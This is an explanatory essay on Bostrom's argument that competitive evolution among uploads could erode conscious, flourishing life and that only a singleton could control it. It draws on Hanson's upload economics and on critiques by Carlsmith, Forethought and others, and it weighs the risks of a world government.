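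Hanson's later book about uploads, *The Age of Em*, often assumes that they will behave as humans typically do. Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2016) that employers would mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. If he is right, selection would start with people already close to Bostrom's second scenario.

All of this assumes that minds can stop enjoying play without becoming worse at their work. Curiosity may help people invent things, and humour and friendship may help them work together. If so, selection would preserve some of each, but only as much as gave a net competitive advantage. Bostrom leaves the question open and asks what grounds we have for confidence that the activities we enjoy will stay adaptive.

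The workers need not be miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warned readers against imagining how they themselves would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their loved ones again. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the same book, lists reasons why uploads might be happier than we expect. Selection would probably favour people who like work, and uploads would be free from physical injury. It would also matter whether happiness makes people work harder.

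The guide quotes Hanson's advice to anyone tempted to "disown" such descendants, which is to study how they would live, and what they would enjoy and take pride in, before rejecting them. He notes that foragers often despised the life of farmers, and farmers that of industrial workers. This is a fair warning against mistaking the habits of one era for lasting values, but contentment alone doesn't answer Bostrom's worry. A world of cheerful drudges could be excellent if pleasure is all that matters, but it would still be a great loss if love, art and understanding matter in themselves.

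### Why present comfort may be temporary

Both scenarios can seem far-fetched to people in rich countries, who have plenty of leisure and few children. Bostrom replies that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which our inherited tastes no longer fit our conditions and selection hasn't had time to adapt them. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best by donating to sperm banks. Few men do this, because people mostly want sex and family life rather than descendants in the abstract, and contraception lets them have sex without having children.

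If technology and society stayed as they are now, selection would gradually lead people to have more children, perhaps by giving them a direct desire for more children or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could produce the same result faster. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and has averaged nine children per woman.

If 1,000 people kept up such a rate and all their children survived to do the same, the tenth generation would number about 3.4 billion. If half of every generation left the group, the tenth generation would still have about 3.3 million members. Losing members greatly slows the growth of a group like this but doesn't necessarily stop it.

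Biology also slows human population growth. A couple can have only about one child a year, and children take well over a decade to mature. This is partly why economies have been able to grow faster than populations, which is the only way average income can rise. Uploads would not face this biological limit because they need no childhood.

In a 1994 article, Hanson works through the consequences for wages. He considers an upload who is a contract lawyer and doesn't mind being copied as long as each copy can earn enough for a life worth living. While lawyers' wages are above that level, a new copy can borrow the money for its hardware and pay off the loan. The copies multiply until wages fall to about the lowest level that any such lawyer will accept. Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves on these terms, wages would still fall, because a few willing ones could fill the market. A large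 fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

The economy could not grow as fast as the population of uploads. In an invented example, the economy doubles every four weeks, far faster than any real economy, while the number of uploads doubles every week. After 12 weeks the economy is 8 times as large and the population 4,096 times, so average income has fallen to 1/512 of what it was. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Unless society limited reproduction, the result would be a Malthusian condition, in which population grows until average income falls to bare subsistence.

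Settling space would not solve the problem, because resources would increase only polynomially while population can increase exponentially. Even if civilization expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it had reached would grow only as the cube of time. After 1,000 years of expansion, doubling that volume would take about another 260 years. In those 260 years, a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10⁷⁸ if nothing limited it, but shortages would stop its growth long before then.

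Some people could be rich even if the average person were poor. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so ordinary people who owned shares or land could become richer even as their wages fell. A participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating each lineage of copies as a single citizen, with one vote and a guaranteed income. Anyone who made copies would have to support them from the lineage's share. Critics answered that someone powerful would have to enforce the rule, and that most individuals might still live in the crowded lineages. The Malthusian argument therefore gives a stronger reason to expect many poor uploads than to expect no rich ones.

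Assadi adds another reason why recent history may be a poor guide. Technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to spread the institutions best suited to any one stage. If progress eventually slows, competition could have much longer to work, and inefficient practices that survive today might disappear.

### Play and art as displays of fitness

Disequilibrium can't explain everything that people do for fun. Our Pleistocene ancestors also did many things with no obvious practical use, long before contraception or modern wealth. One evolutionary explanation is that such behaviour is a hard-to-fake signal. Only a fit peacock can survive with a huge tail, so a peahen can reliably judge his fitness by it. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may similarly show off a healthy body or a quick mind.

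This offers some hope, because future minds may also need to show strangers what they are capable of. Selection might then preserve play, art or even consciousness because they reveal the abilities of those who have them.

Bostrom finds this hope hard to rule out but gives three reasons for doubt. One is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying themselves. This objection removes only part of the hope, because people also compete for prestige and allies. Bostrom quotes a passage that counts national road systems and the Moon landings as displays.

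His second reason is that advanced minds may have easier ways to prove their qualities. A bank considering a loan checks the applicant's accounts rather than guessing his wealth from his watch. In the future, an auditor might similarly inspect a mind and certify what it can do. The certificate would still be hard to fake, but an honest applicant could get one without spending years learning the violin. This seems the strongest of his doubts, because an auditor could test a copy of an upload in ways that are impossible with a living brain.

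Finally, the displays that survive might not be worth having, because selection favours signals that convince others, whether or not they add anything to life. Bostrom compares the possible displays to a nightingale's song and a toad's croak. Among humans, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest destroyed large amounts of their own wealth at ceremonies, and young men join gang fights to look tough.

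### Extinction or a shrinking share

Bostrom calls agents that stay conscious and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Rivals could outcompete them in two ways. They could take the eudaemonic agents' resources and drive them extinct, as typically happens when species compete for the same niche. Or they could grow faster, in which case the eudaemonic agents might survive forever, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but with a shrinking share of the world's population and wealth.

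Which of these happens depends partly on property rights. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if these rights were enforced almost perfectly, "hobbyists", his earlier term for such agents, would suffer only a decline in their relative position. Without such enforcement, they would risk extinction. He thought enforcement this strict would be hard to achieve over cosmic distances.

An invented example shows how different the two outcomes are. Suppose eudaemonic agents and their rivals begin with equal wealth, and the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 1% a year while their rivals' grows by 2%. After 1,000 years the eudaemonic agents own only about 0.005% of the total wealth, but they are about 21,000 times richer than when they started.

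In the 2004 essay, Bostrom calls even this kind of decline a disaster, because the faster-growing agents would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. In 2002 he was less certain, and wrote that whether a loss of relative position counted as a whimper depended on how much potential it wasted.

The more cautious version is easier to defend because a falling share is not bad in itself. Later in the 2004 essay, Bostrom accepts that non-eudaemonic agents could be beneficial on balance if they increased the total amount of resources. Property-owning robots without feelings could reduce the eudaemonic agents' share and still leave them with more than they would otherwise have had. In the example, the eudaemonic agents may have lost nothing if their rivals grow rich through inventions and trade, but they do lose if the rivals claim stars that the eudaemonic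 agents would have reached later. This can happen even if everyone respects existing property, since unclaimed space goes to whoever arrives first, as in Hanson's race.

How bad that loss would be depends on how value increases with resources. Suppose eudaemonic agents keep our solar system and their rivals take the rest of the galaxy, which has at least 100 billion stars. Almost all of the galaxy's potential value is lost if twice as many good lives are twice as valuable, but the most important things have survived if it matters most that love, art and understanding continue somewhere. Bostrom's definition of a whimper fits the first view better, because it includes futures that achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

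The kind of agents that take the rest also matters, because unconscious outsourcers would add nothing of value to the galaxy, while contented workers might add a good deal. Assadi uses the term "value erosion" for a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential through competitive pressure, and leaves open whether a future nobody chose would be bad enough to qualify. Hanson was calmer about the prospect in 1994, when he advised readers who didn't want to be copied many times to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

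## Bostrom's 2004 argument that only a singleton could control evolution

Bostrom argues that if civilization were heading for one of the two futures he describes, people could learn to steer evolution, but only if they coordinated. He is answering the fatalist, who would say that nothing can be done because constant toil must win in the end if it is fitter than a life with play in it.

In numbered form (the numbering is not his), the argument runs:

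1. Left to itself, selection will favour agents that give up consciousness or everything they enjoy, and these agents will displace eudaemonic ones.
2. There are only two remedies: stop such agents from arising, or change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents do well.
3. Nobody can rely on stopping them from arising.
4. Free markets will not change the fitness function enough, so some authority must do it.
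5. An authority that has rivals will lose ground to them if it does this, and selection will return at a higher level.
6. A singleton has no rivals, so it can do this without falling behind anyone.

Therefore, if the first premise is true, only a singleton can prevent the bad outcome in the long run.

Bostrom assumes the first premise for the sake of argument. Given that premise, if fast-growing agents exist and conditions keep favouring them, they win, so anyone who wants a different result has to remove either the agents or the conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, gives much the same two options: prevent the more competitive value system from arising, or keep it from growing large enough to matter.

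### Stopping dangerous agents from arising

Random copying errors would be relatively easy to prevent. Engineers could compare each copy of an upload with the original several times before running it. They could encrypt the control systems of self-copying machines, so that a random change would almost certainly wreck the machine instead of producing a working variant. Even without such technology, parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations, or use cloning to avoid the shuffling of genes.

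New kinds of agent can also appear without copying errors. Someone who connects modules from different minds, or adds a new ability to an old mind, may get a combination that nobody predicted. A person can also become a single-minded maximizer while growing up, or after coming across an idea, despite showing no sign of it at birth. Preventing all this might require a society that bans self-improvement and never reorganizes itself. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

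A harder problem is that some of these agents already exist. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload if they could, copy themselves many times and gladly give up leisure to get ahead. Their copies would then come to dominate even if we had perfect control over new variants. He sees no practical and ethical way to make such people disappear. He therefore calls prevention "a non-starter" as the main strategy and reserves it for cases where the harm is clear and preventing it takes few resources and is ethically acceptable, such as a law against building powerful artificial intelligences whose goals are hostile to human values.

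Carlsmith gives prevention a larger role, because some rivals can't be bargained with. Colonists who burn resources in a race none of them wants can gain from an agreement to slow down. But Carlsmith also imagines "locusts", agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake, and so would have no reason to agree. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on such agents, but he finds the idea frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him.

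### Changing what selection rewards

The other remedy is to change the fitness function. Bostrom rejects the complaint that this would mean propping up the weak, because who counts as strong already depends partly on how people have organized society. He also doesn't want every niche to favour eudaemonic agents, since other kinds of agent can be useful to eudaemonic ones. He sees danger only in agents that would shrink the total room for eudaemonic life.

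Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic agents to banning outsourcing outright. He assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs, so a ban would be expensive. With a tax, people would outsource only the tasks where it brought the largest gains, and the authority could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

Suppose outsourcers and eudaemonic agents in one society start with equal wealth, which grows by 3% a year for the outsourcers and 2% for the eudaemonic agents. Without a tax, the eudaemonic share falls to about 27% after a century and below 1% after five centuries. If the government instead takes 0.5% of the outsourcers' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups grow at 2.5% and their shares stay equal. However, the tax holds the whole society's growth at 2.5%, whereas without it growth would rise towards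 3% as the outsourcers took over.

### Why a free market would not be enough

A tax may not be necessary, since people who value eudaemonic life could spend their own money on it. Outsourcing might also be a form of investment, which earns resources that people can later spend on living well, and governments don't usually tax investment to make people consume more today. But Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a market would strike the right balance.

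One problem is that property rights may fail. If non-eudaemonic agents became immensely powerful, they could rob the others in a coup, through a long series of small assaults, or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. This isn't certain, since being more productive doesn't make an agent better at theft, but the richer side can usually afford more soldiers and lobbyists. Even if everyone respected existing property, the cosmic commons would still be open to a race like the one Hanson describes.

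Values may also drift. Eudaemonic agents can last only if they live forever without changing their preferences, pass those preferences on undiluted to nearly all their descendants, or gain at least as many converts as they lose. Even a low rate of loss adds up over long periods. If one eudaemonic agent in a thousand abandoned that way of life each year and no others converted to it, about 37% would be left after 1,000 years and less than 1% after 5,000.

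Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" as a defence against drift. Before making a major change to your own mind, you would give agents you trust the power to reverse it if they believed your earlier self would not have approved of the result. An upload could appoint an unmodified copy of itself as the overseer. But a pact would not stop agents who are happy to drift.

The third reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, meaning that everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they paid for it. A million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference. So they all spend their money on other things, and the eudaemonic agents die out.

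Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a numerical example of a similar problem, in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilizations, and places almost no value on other people's simulations. If they act separately, they all choose simulations. If they all switched, each would get a million galaxies of happy civilizations, which would be a thousand times better by their own standards. But each would do slightly better if everyone else switched and they didn't.

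Governments prevent free-riding by making everyone pay. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would let people solve the problem with voluntary contracts, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. Some people might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that they had no reason to pay for it. The large gains from cooperating also depend on the assumption that twice as much of a good is always worth twice as much. If people instead spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared causes, which fits how they behave today, making those causes cheaper won't lead them to spend more.

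This argument also favours some singletons over others. In another of Forethought's examples, 10 billion people who share $100 trillion equally and coordinate spend $99 trillion on the shared good, while a single person who controls all the money spends nothing on it. A democratic world government could therefore solve the public-goods problem, but a world dictator with ordinary selfish tastes would not.

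All three market failures are reasons to have an authority that can tax and enforce laws. Many separate governments could do that, so Bostrom needs a further argument to show that there must be only one.

### A detour through war

Bostrom considers what would happen if property rights failed completely and a general war for resources broke out. The less efficient eudaemonic agents would not necessarily die out as a species of plant or animal would, because they could negotiate. Eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents would probably join shifting alliances based on what each ally had to offer, rather than fight as two opposing sides.

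Advanced minds might also be able to commit themselves permanently, which human allies cannot do. An agent could let its partners scan its mind, or alter its own motives so that it would never want to defect. Rival coalitions would then bid for agents who had not yet joined one. Some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the coalition that eventually won, and since none of its members could later change sides, those agents would be safe forever.

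This hope is modest, and it assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, that permanent commitments are possible, and that some eudaemonic agents pick the winning side. Those that pick the losing side might lose everything. The war would also use up resources on weapons and security, probably kill many of the participants, and prevent useful cooperation while it lasted.

Bostrom calls this path a detour because it ends in a kind of singleton anyway, a victorious alliance that can enforce basic laws on all its members and that no outsider can challenge. He argues that creating a singleton directly would achieve the same result with less risk and without most of the waste.

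Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can end dangerous competition depends heavily on his broad definition of a singleton. If any stable arrangement that ends such competition counts as one, the claim is nearly true by definition. It becomes much stronger, and much easier to dispute, if "singleton" means a world government. Bostrom's argument supports the broad version, so it doesn't establish whether a binding treaty among independent powers would work just as well as a world government.

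### Selection returns among rival powers

In the central step of his argument, Bostrom considers a power that protects eudaemonic life within its borders but has rivals outside them. He accepts that such a power might control how its own population evolves. But unless its policies also happen to maximize its productivity, rivals that care only about their competitive position will outgrow it. Selection then operates among powers instead of among the power's citizens. In the long run, the eudaemonic power must give up its policies or become marginal or extinct.

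In the earlier tax example, the tax held the two groups' shares steady by keeping the society's growth at 2.5%. A rival society of equal size that consisted entirely of outsourcers would grow at 3%.

| Years | Wealth of the slower power (start = 1) | Wealth of the faster power (start = 1) | Slower power's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 12 | 19 | 38% |
| 500 | 230,000 | 2.6 million | 8% |
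| 1,000 | 53 billion | 6.9 trillion | 0.8% |

The tax has kept eudaemonic agents' share of wealth at half within the slower-growing power, but their share of the world's wealth has fallen from a quarter to less than half a percent.

Bostrom points out that the long run could be short if uploads reproduce quickly. If the rates in the example were weekly instead of annual, the thousand periods would pass in about 19 years. A government that expected to fall behind might also cut its eudaemonic policies at once, long before selection would have eliminated them. The same foresight could lead the powers to negotiate, which Bostrom doesn't discuss at this point.

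The figures depend on the gap in growth rates lasting for a very long time. Wealth can't grow 53 billion times over on a fixed stock of resources unless people learn to get vastly more value from the same matter and energy. If both powers stopped growing after 200 years, the slower one would still have about 27% of their combined wealth. The example also assumes that the slower power's values reduce its growth every year, although Carl Shulman later questioned whether patient competitors would have to give up growth for their values.

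### When a smaller share becomes a danger

After 500 years, the slower-growing power in the example has only 8% of the wealth, but it is 230,000 times richer than it was at the start. Whether it is in danger depends on what its rival can do with a larger share.

Assadi doubts that wealth translates directly into the power to conquer. A coalition with only 5% of the world's output might still have a lot of leverage over one with 95% if it had nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its political influence is far more than a twentieth as great, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul with artillery. The slower-growing power in the example would fall to 5% of output after about 605 years, and by this reasoning it might still be safe.

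But a fixed advantage for defenders only delays the danger while the gap in growth continues. Suppose both powers spend the same fraction of their wealth on arms, and an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. The slower power is then safe for about 226 years. If the attacker needs a hundred times the defender's strength, the slower power is safe for about 946 years, and if a thousand times, for about 1,420. Each tenfold increase in the defender's advantage adds another 473 years. The slower power could gain the same extra time by spending ten times as large a fraction of its wealth on arms as its rival does, but that would leave less money for the way of life it was trying to protect.

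Lasting safety therefore requires that either the growth gap closes or defence stops depending on relative wealth. The second might happen in space. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that widespread settlement could make defence permanently dominant, which would freeze the distribution of power. A eudaemonic power could then keep its star systems however rich its neighbours became.

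How much this weakens the case for a singleton depends on the goal. Bostrom's stronger goal is to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents own, and his weaker one is to keep that total from falling to zero. A well-defended local power could achieve the weaker goal without a singleton. The stronger goal would be much harder, because faster rivals would still reach most of the unclaimed stars first. Premise 5 is therefore more convincing as an argument about who gets the rest of the universe than as an argument that eudaemonic life would die out.

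### Selection inside a singleton's borders

A singleton has no outside competitors, so nobody can punish it for being less productive than it could be. The people and organizations within it still compete, and Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to manage this competition to survive, since otherwise some internal group might grow strong enough to overturn its constitution. He suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, perhaps with a ban on creating the most dangerous types. A singleton could also limit what non-eudaemonic agents may own.

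Some early readers thought this was the real difficulty. In a mailing-list reply to the essay, Michael Wilson (2004) imagined a "Sysop", a governing machine that prevents minds from harming one another. Even under a Sysop, conscious and unconscious minds would go on competing in other ways unless something kept them apart. A singleton must therefore deal with peaceful competition as well as prevent harm.

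Carlsmith asks whether a singleton would have to shut down all selection processes to control evolution, and what that would even mean. Selection happens at many levels, including among firms and ideas. It can even change what a single agent wants, because agents who start to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those who value it only as a means.

In Bostrom's argument, a singleton needs to stop only those processes that would push out eudaemonic life or weaken the singleton's own ability to act. Competition between two restaurants, for example, does no harm if the winner gets more customers but no power to change the law. Bostrom thinks a singleton could therefore allow novelty and experiment, since it could step in later if something went wrong. But it would have to recognize the problem while it was still strong enough to fix it.

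Bostrom distrusted markets partly because rich non-eudaemonic agents could influence legislation, and they could try to influence a singleton too. If the singleton let their share of wealth grow, their influence would probably grow with it, until they could repeal the tax. If the singleton waited a few centuries to propose the tax, it might never pass. A tax that kept their share constant from the start would also limit their political influence, a benefit Bostrom doesn't mention.

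A world government might also fall apart for ordinary political reasons. Assadi points out that having one would make it possible to avoid a future nobody chose, but wouldn't guarantee that outcome. A world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only about a thousandth of the time the Earth is likely to remain habitable.

Advanced AI might make a government more durable than any in history. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a ruling power that builds an AI system whose goal is to enforce a constitution. The rulers store copies of the system in several places in case one is destroyed. As the system's successors learn and change, the rulers reload the original to check that the successors still have the same goal, as if Americans could bring back Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution meant. This could keep a constitution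 in force indefinitely, provided that its authors had specified the right goal.

Even a perfectly stable singleton could face rivals beyond its reach. Assadi notes that the problem would return each time civilizations from different planets met. Carlsmith concedes that a civilization that had restrained its growth would lose to aliens that had not, or get caught in an arms race with them, but guesses that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach. Sebastian Hagen, another participant in the 2004 mailing-list discussion, argued that two civilizations would be very unlikely to reach superintelligence at about the same time. The first would probably be so far ahead that a little inefficiency would make no difference, though this would reassure only that civilization.

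### Binding distant colonists

A singleton that settles space would have difficulty catching runaway colonists, as Hanson pointed out. Torres (2018), in Nautilus, objects more broadly that no government could keep order over cosmic distances. Police who arrive three weeks after a robbery are of little use, and the delays in space would be far longer. A signal takes about 20 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away.

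*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, distinguishes delays by their length. Delays within the solar system are trivial, at minutes or hours. Delays between neighbouring stars are years or decades, comparable to those that ancient empires dealt with, and would matter less to people who lived much longer. Only delays of thousands of years or more would create some of the problems Torres describes. The comparison with empires is only partly reassuring, since distant provinces often broke away.

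The reply also argues that advanced civilizations would no longer be subject to natural selection, because uploads would have no genes to pass on and no threatening environment. This argument is much less convincing, because uploads that differed in how often they copied themselves would meet Lewontin's conditions for selection even if nothing threatened them.

Bostrom treats distance as "at root a technical problem". His solution is for the singleton to give everyone it sends out a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of these laws would require colonists to make sure that any descendants or new probes had the same desire. Another would raise the standard of checking as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could put off large-scale colonization until it had the technology to do this, because it would have no rival that might colonize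 space first.

The chance of defection would have to fall quickly. If each new colony had a fixed one in 10,000 chance of defecting, a single line of colonies that crossed the galaxy in 5,000 hops would have about a 39% chance of producing a defector, and there would be a great many such lines. Even a falling risk might not be enough, because the number of new colonies would rise. If stars fill space evenly, each doubling of the distance from home adds about eight times as many colonies as the previous doubling. The risk per colony must then fall by more than a factor of eight with each doubling, or the expected number of defectors will grow without limit. Loyal neighbours could stop some defectors, but one at the frontier with empty space ahead could escape, as Hanson's "sooners" would.

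Bostrom's answer also relies on the remedy he rejected earlier. He had argued that nobody could count on preventing dangerous agents from arising, because minds change unpredictably as they grow and learn. Yet his plan for distant colonies works only if colonists and all their descendants keep one desire unchanged for millions of years.

The plan is less hopeless than general prevention for two reasons. The singleton would choose who left, so it wouldn't start with a population that already included maximizers. It would also need to preserve only the colonists' desire to obey the law, and could let everything else about them change. Checking for one desire should be easier than predicting a whole character. But a mind that keeps the desire to obey may still come to interpret the law differently, and headquarters would be too far away to settle the question.

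### What the argument does not recommend

Bostrom presents the argument as a preliminary study, and its conclusion depends on the first premise. Someone who thinks that play and consciousness will always be evolutionarily advantageous can accept every later step and still see no reason to create a singleton.

Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should now try to build a singleton, even if the first premise is true, because a singleton would reduce some risks but increase others, including the risk of permanent global oppression.

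Carlsmith adds that people who favour more central control tend to picture the version they like best, which may not be the one they get. Even if it were not tyrannical, a single authority could be incompetent, crush newcomers as guilds and monopolies have done, or end learning and exploration.

The methods that would make a good singleton last would work equally well for a bad one. Forethought describes a future dictatorship whose rulers design their subjects to support the regime. The rulers would need no secret police because they would be certain that nobody would ever rebel. Bostrom's loyal colonists would be much like these subjects, and they would spread a cruel law to other star systems as faithfully as a kind one.

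## Bostrom's case for and against a singleton, 2006 to 2014

Bostrom mentioned the dangers of a singleton only briefly in his 2004 essay. He discussed them more in "What is a Singleton?", a seven-page note written in 2005 and published in 2006. He wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines far more intelligent than people, includes a chapter on what might happen if no singleton formed.

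### Four problems a good singleton could solve

The note lists four coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist at the top level. One is arms races, especially over future weapons based on nanotechnology. Such races are expensive even if they never lead to war, and could cause extinction if they do. Another is a race to settle space that uses up the cosmic commons. The last is harmful evolution, which a singleton could prevent by changing the fitness function, as the 2004 essay had argued.

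The remaining problem is extreme inequality. A state, an elite or even one person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. Bostrom admits that the winner might also form a singleton. His remedy is to create a different singleton before anyone gains such a lead, one that shares the benefits more equally.

An invented example shows why the timing matters. Ten countries are equally likely to win a race for all the world's resources. Each values getting everything at 1, a tenth at 0.8 and nothing at 0, because the first tenth covers most of what its people want. Racing is worth 0.1 to each country on average, while an agreement to share equally is worth 0.8, so all ten should sign. But a country that has already pulled ahead and has a 90% chance of winning would refuse, because racing is now worth 0.9 to it.

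### Hanson's model and the missing singleton

Bostrom writes that Hanson's model predicts a burnt commons "in the absence of a singleton". He knew the paper, in which Hanson thanks him for his comments, but Hanson's actual condition is that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases.

To replace Hanson's condition with his own, Bostrom has to assume that only a singleton could enforce property rights at the frontier. A singleton could do so almost by definition, because it controls how territory is allocated in its domain. But the claim that nothing else could needs an argument, since neighbouring colonists might police one another, or independent powers might divide up space by treaty before anyone left.

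Hanson's emails to Wei Dai give Bostrom some support. Hanson feared that separate regions would still race one another, and stopping them might take an authority over the whole front. But Hanson had not modelled this case, so Bostrom's version is a plausible inference from the model and Hanson's doubts about enforcement, not a result of the model itself.

Bostrom could answer that a treaty strong enough to stop the race would count as a singleton. But then the statement, like the 2004 argument, would give no reason to prefer a central authority to a treaty. The answer also wouldn't cover Sandberg's case of probes sent straight to distant galaxies, where Hanson's prediction might fail even without a singleton or property rights.

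### The dangers of having only one

The main danger of a singleton is that it could turn out bad. States can too, but a bad singleton would mean a bad outcome for a whole civilization.

A bad singleton would also escape the outside pressures that limit the damage a bad state can do. Bostrom writes that other states may overtake or invade a country that has ruined its economy, some of its people may emigrate, inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it, and more successful societies give its reformers a model. *The Future of Humanity* (2009) adds that new technology for surveillance and law enforcement might also make a singleton immune to revolt from within.

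Some of these protections come from the same selection among powers that the 2004 essay treated as a threat. The two positions are consistent because this selection works against weakness of any sort. It can bring down a stagnant tyranny, but also a society that spends heavily on play and art, and it may leave an efficient tyranny standing. Emigration and example depend instead on where people would rather live. A singleton could therefore keep much of the benefit of competition by letting people move between different societies while preventing those societies from conquering one another.

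Bostrom similarly suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within its borders. This would help it notice and correct honest mistakes. But it would offer little protection against a singleton that had already turned bad, because that singleton could abolish the variety.

Another disadvantage is bureaucracy. Some singletons would add a layer of government, and whether the gains from coordination would outweigh the resulting inefficiency depends on the singleton's structure and technology and on how serious the coordination problems are. A machine that enforced a few background rules might add little inefficiency, while a world government that administered everything might add a great deal.

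Bostrom argues that creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to impose it by force on rivals that still had significant power. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton could also do harm, for example if a coalition started a war to stop a leading country from getting too far ahead.

### A forecast that is not a recommendation

In the same note, Bostrom put forward the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought it more likely true than not, partly because the scale of human organization has long been growing and partly for technological and political reasons. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and artificial intelligence could all make a singleton easier to create. So could a catastrophe, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. However, he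 thought wider use of cryptography might make strongly centralized control harder. The hypothesis sets no deadline, so the existence of many independent states today is hardly evidence against it.

Most of these reasons would apply equally to a good singleton and a bad one. Surveillance and mind control might even favour the bad one, because they could let it suppress opposition forever. Public opinion is the only factor on the list that makes a singleton's likelihood depend on its merits. Bostrom thinks "enlightened resistance" may make a singleton less likely if its drawbacks and risks outweigh its benefits.

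The forecast is disputed. *Superintelligence 17*, part of a reading-group guide to the 2014 book, warns that Bostrom's brief treatment of worlds with many powers probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus, and names Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the opposite view. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the picture of a single titanic mind that consolidates all cognition "almost certainly wrong". If they are right, a singleton won't arise from one such mind, but it could still arise in other ways, because many minds can live under one government.

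### A world of copied workers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls an outcome "multipolar" if several superintelligent powers still compete after machines have overtaken people. He studied such outcomes because some people hoped that several machines would keep one another in check, and because such a world might come about whether or not anyone planned it.

Much of the chapter comes from the 2004 essay, including the outsourced minds, the drudgery, the auditors who make displays unnecessary, and the criticism of the belief that evolution leads to good outcomes. But Bostrom leaves out the argument that only a singleton could control evolution, and he no longer uses the word "eudaemonic". He puts the economics first, drawing heavily on Hanson.

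If machines can do nearly every job and are cheap to copy, wages fall to roughly the cost of running a machine, which may be far less than a person needs to live. Bostrom compares workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. The number later recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure. Similarly, some people might keep their jobs because customers prefer human artists, athletes or leaders.

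People also have an advantage over horses because they can own capital. Owners of capital receive about 30% of the world's income and workers about 70%. If machines did all the work and counted as capital, the owners' share would approach 100%. If total income also grew tenfold, then for every 100 units of income today, owners would go from 30 to nearly 1,000 and workers from 70 to almost nothing.

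Even modest savings could then make someone rich, but many people have none. Bostrom notes that 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth. Governments could support them, and he thinks a single country might be able to pay everyone on Earth a generous income with the share of its economy that many countries now spend on foreign aid. This would work only while population grew slowly.

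Bostrom imagines that most biological humans might end up idle, living on tiny investment returns. The guide's *Superintelligence 18* calls this possible but not especially likely, since people with some investments would do well unless they lost them to theft or had too many descendants.

An employer of digital workers could store a copy of a well-trained mind just after a holiday, a good night's sleep and a rousing speech, then start fresh copies every morning and delete them at night. Deleting a tired worker might be cheaper than letting it sleep. Some jobs, such as writing a book, would need longer-lived copies that could remember their earlier work.

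Bostrom doubts that it would matter much whether these workers were legally slaves. A free worker on a subsistence wage has nothing left after paying for necessities, and employers could copy minds that would willingly hand back any surplus. In the discussion below the guide, Hanson called this last idea fanciful and objected that earning a low wage is not like being a slave, since most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves.

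The chapter leaves open whether such workers would be happy. The most productive state of mind might be joyful eagerness or an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. Bostrom illustrates the worst case with a runner on a steep treadmill who will get no break until death, 49 years away. A world full of such lives would be worse than an empty one, unlike the two scenarios in the 2004 essay.

The uninhabited society of the 2004 essay is at the other extreme, with no conscious beings left to enjoy its wonders. Bostrom later calls it "a Disneyland without children", but the phrase adds no new evidence that competition would lead there.

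### From several powers to one

A world with several powers might become a singleton if a further breakthrough gave one of them a decisive lead. If machines did research thousands of times faster than people, a lead of a few days might be enough, unless spies spread the discovery just as fast. The threat of retaliation might also deter less than it does now, because a power made up of digital minds could lose nine-tenths of its population and restore it from backups.

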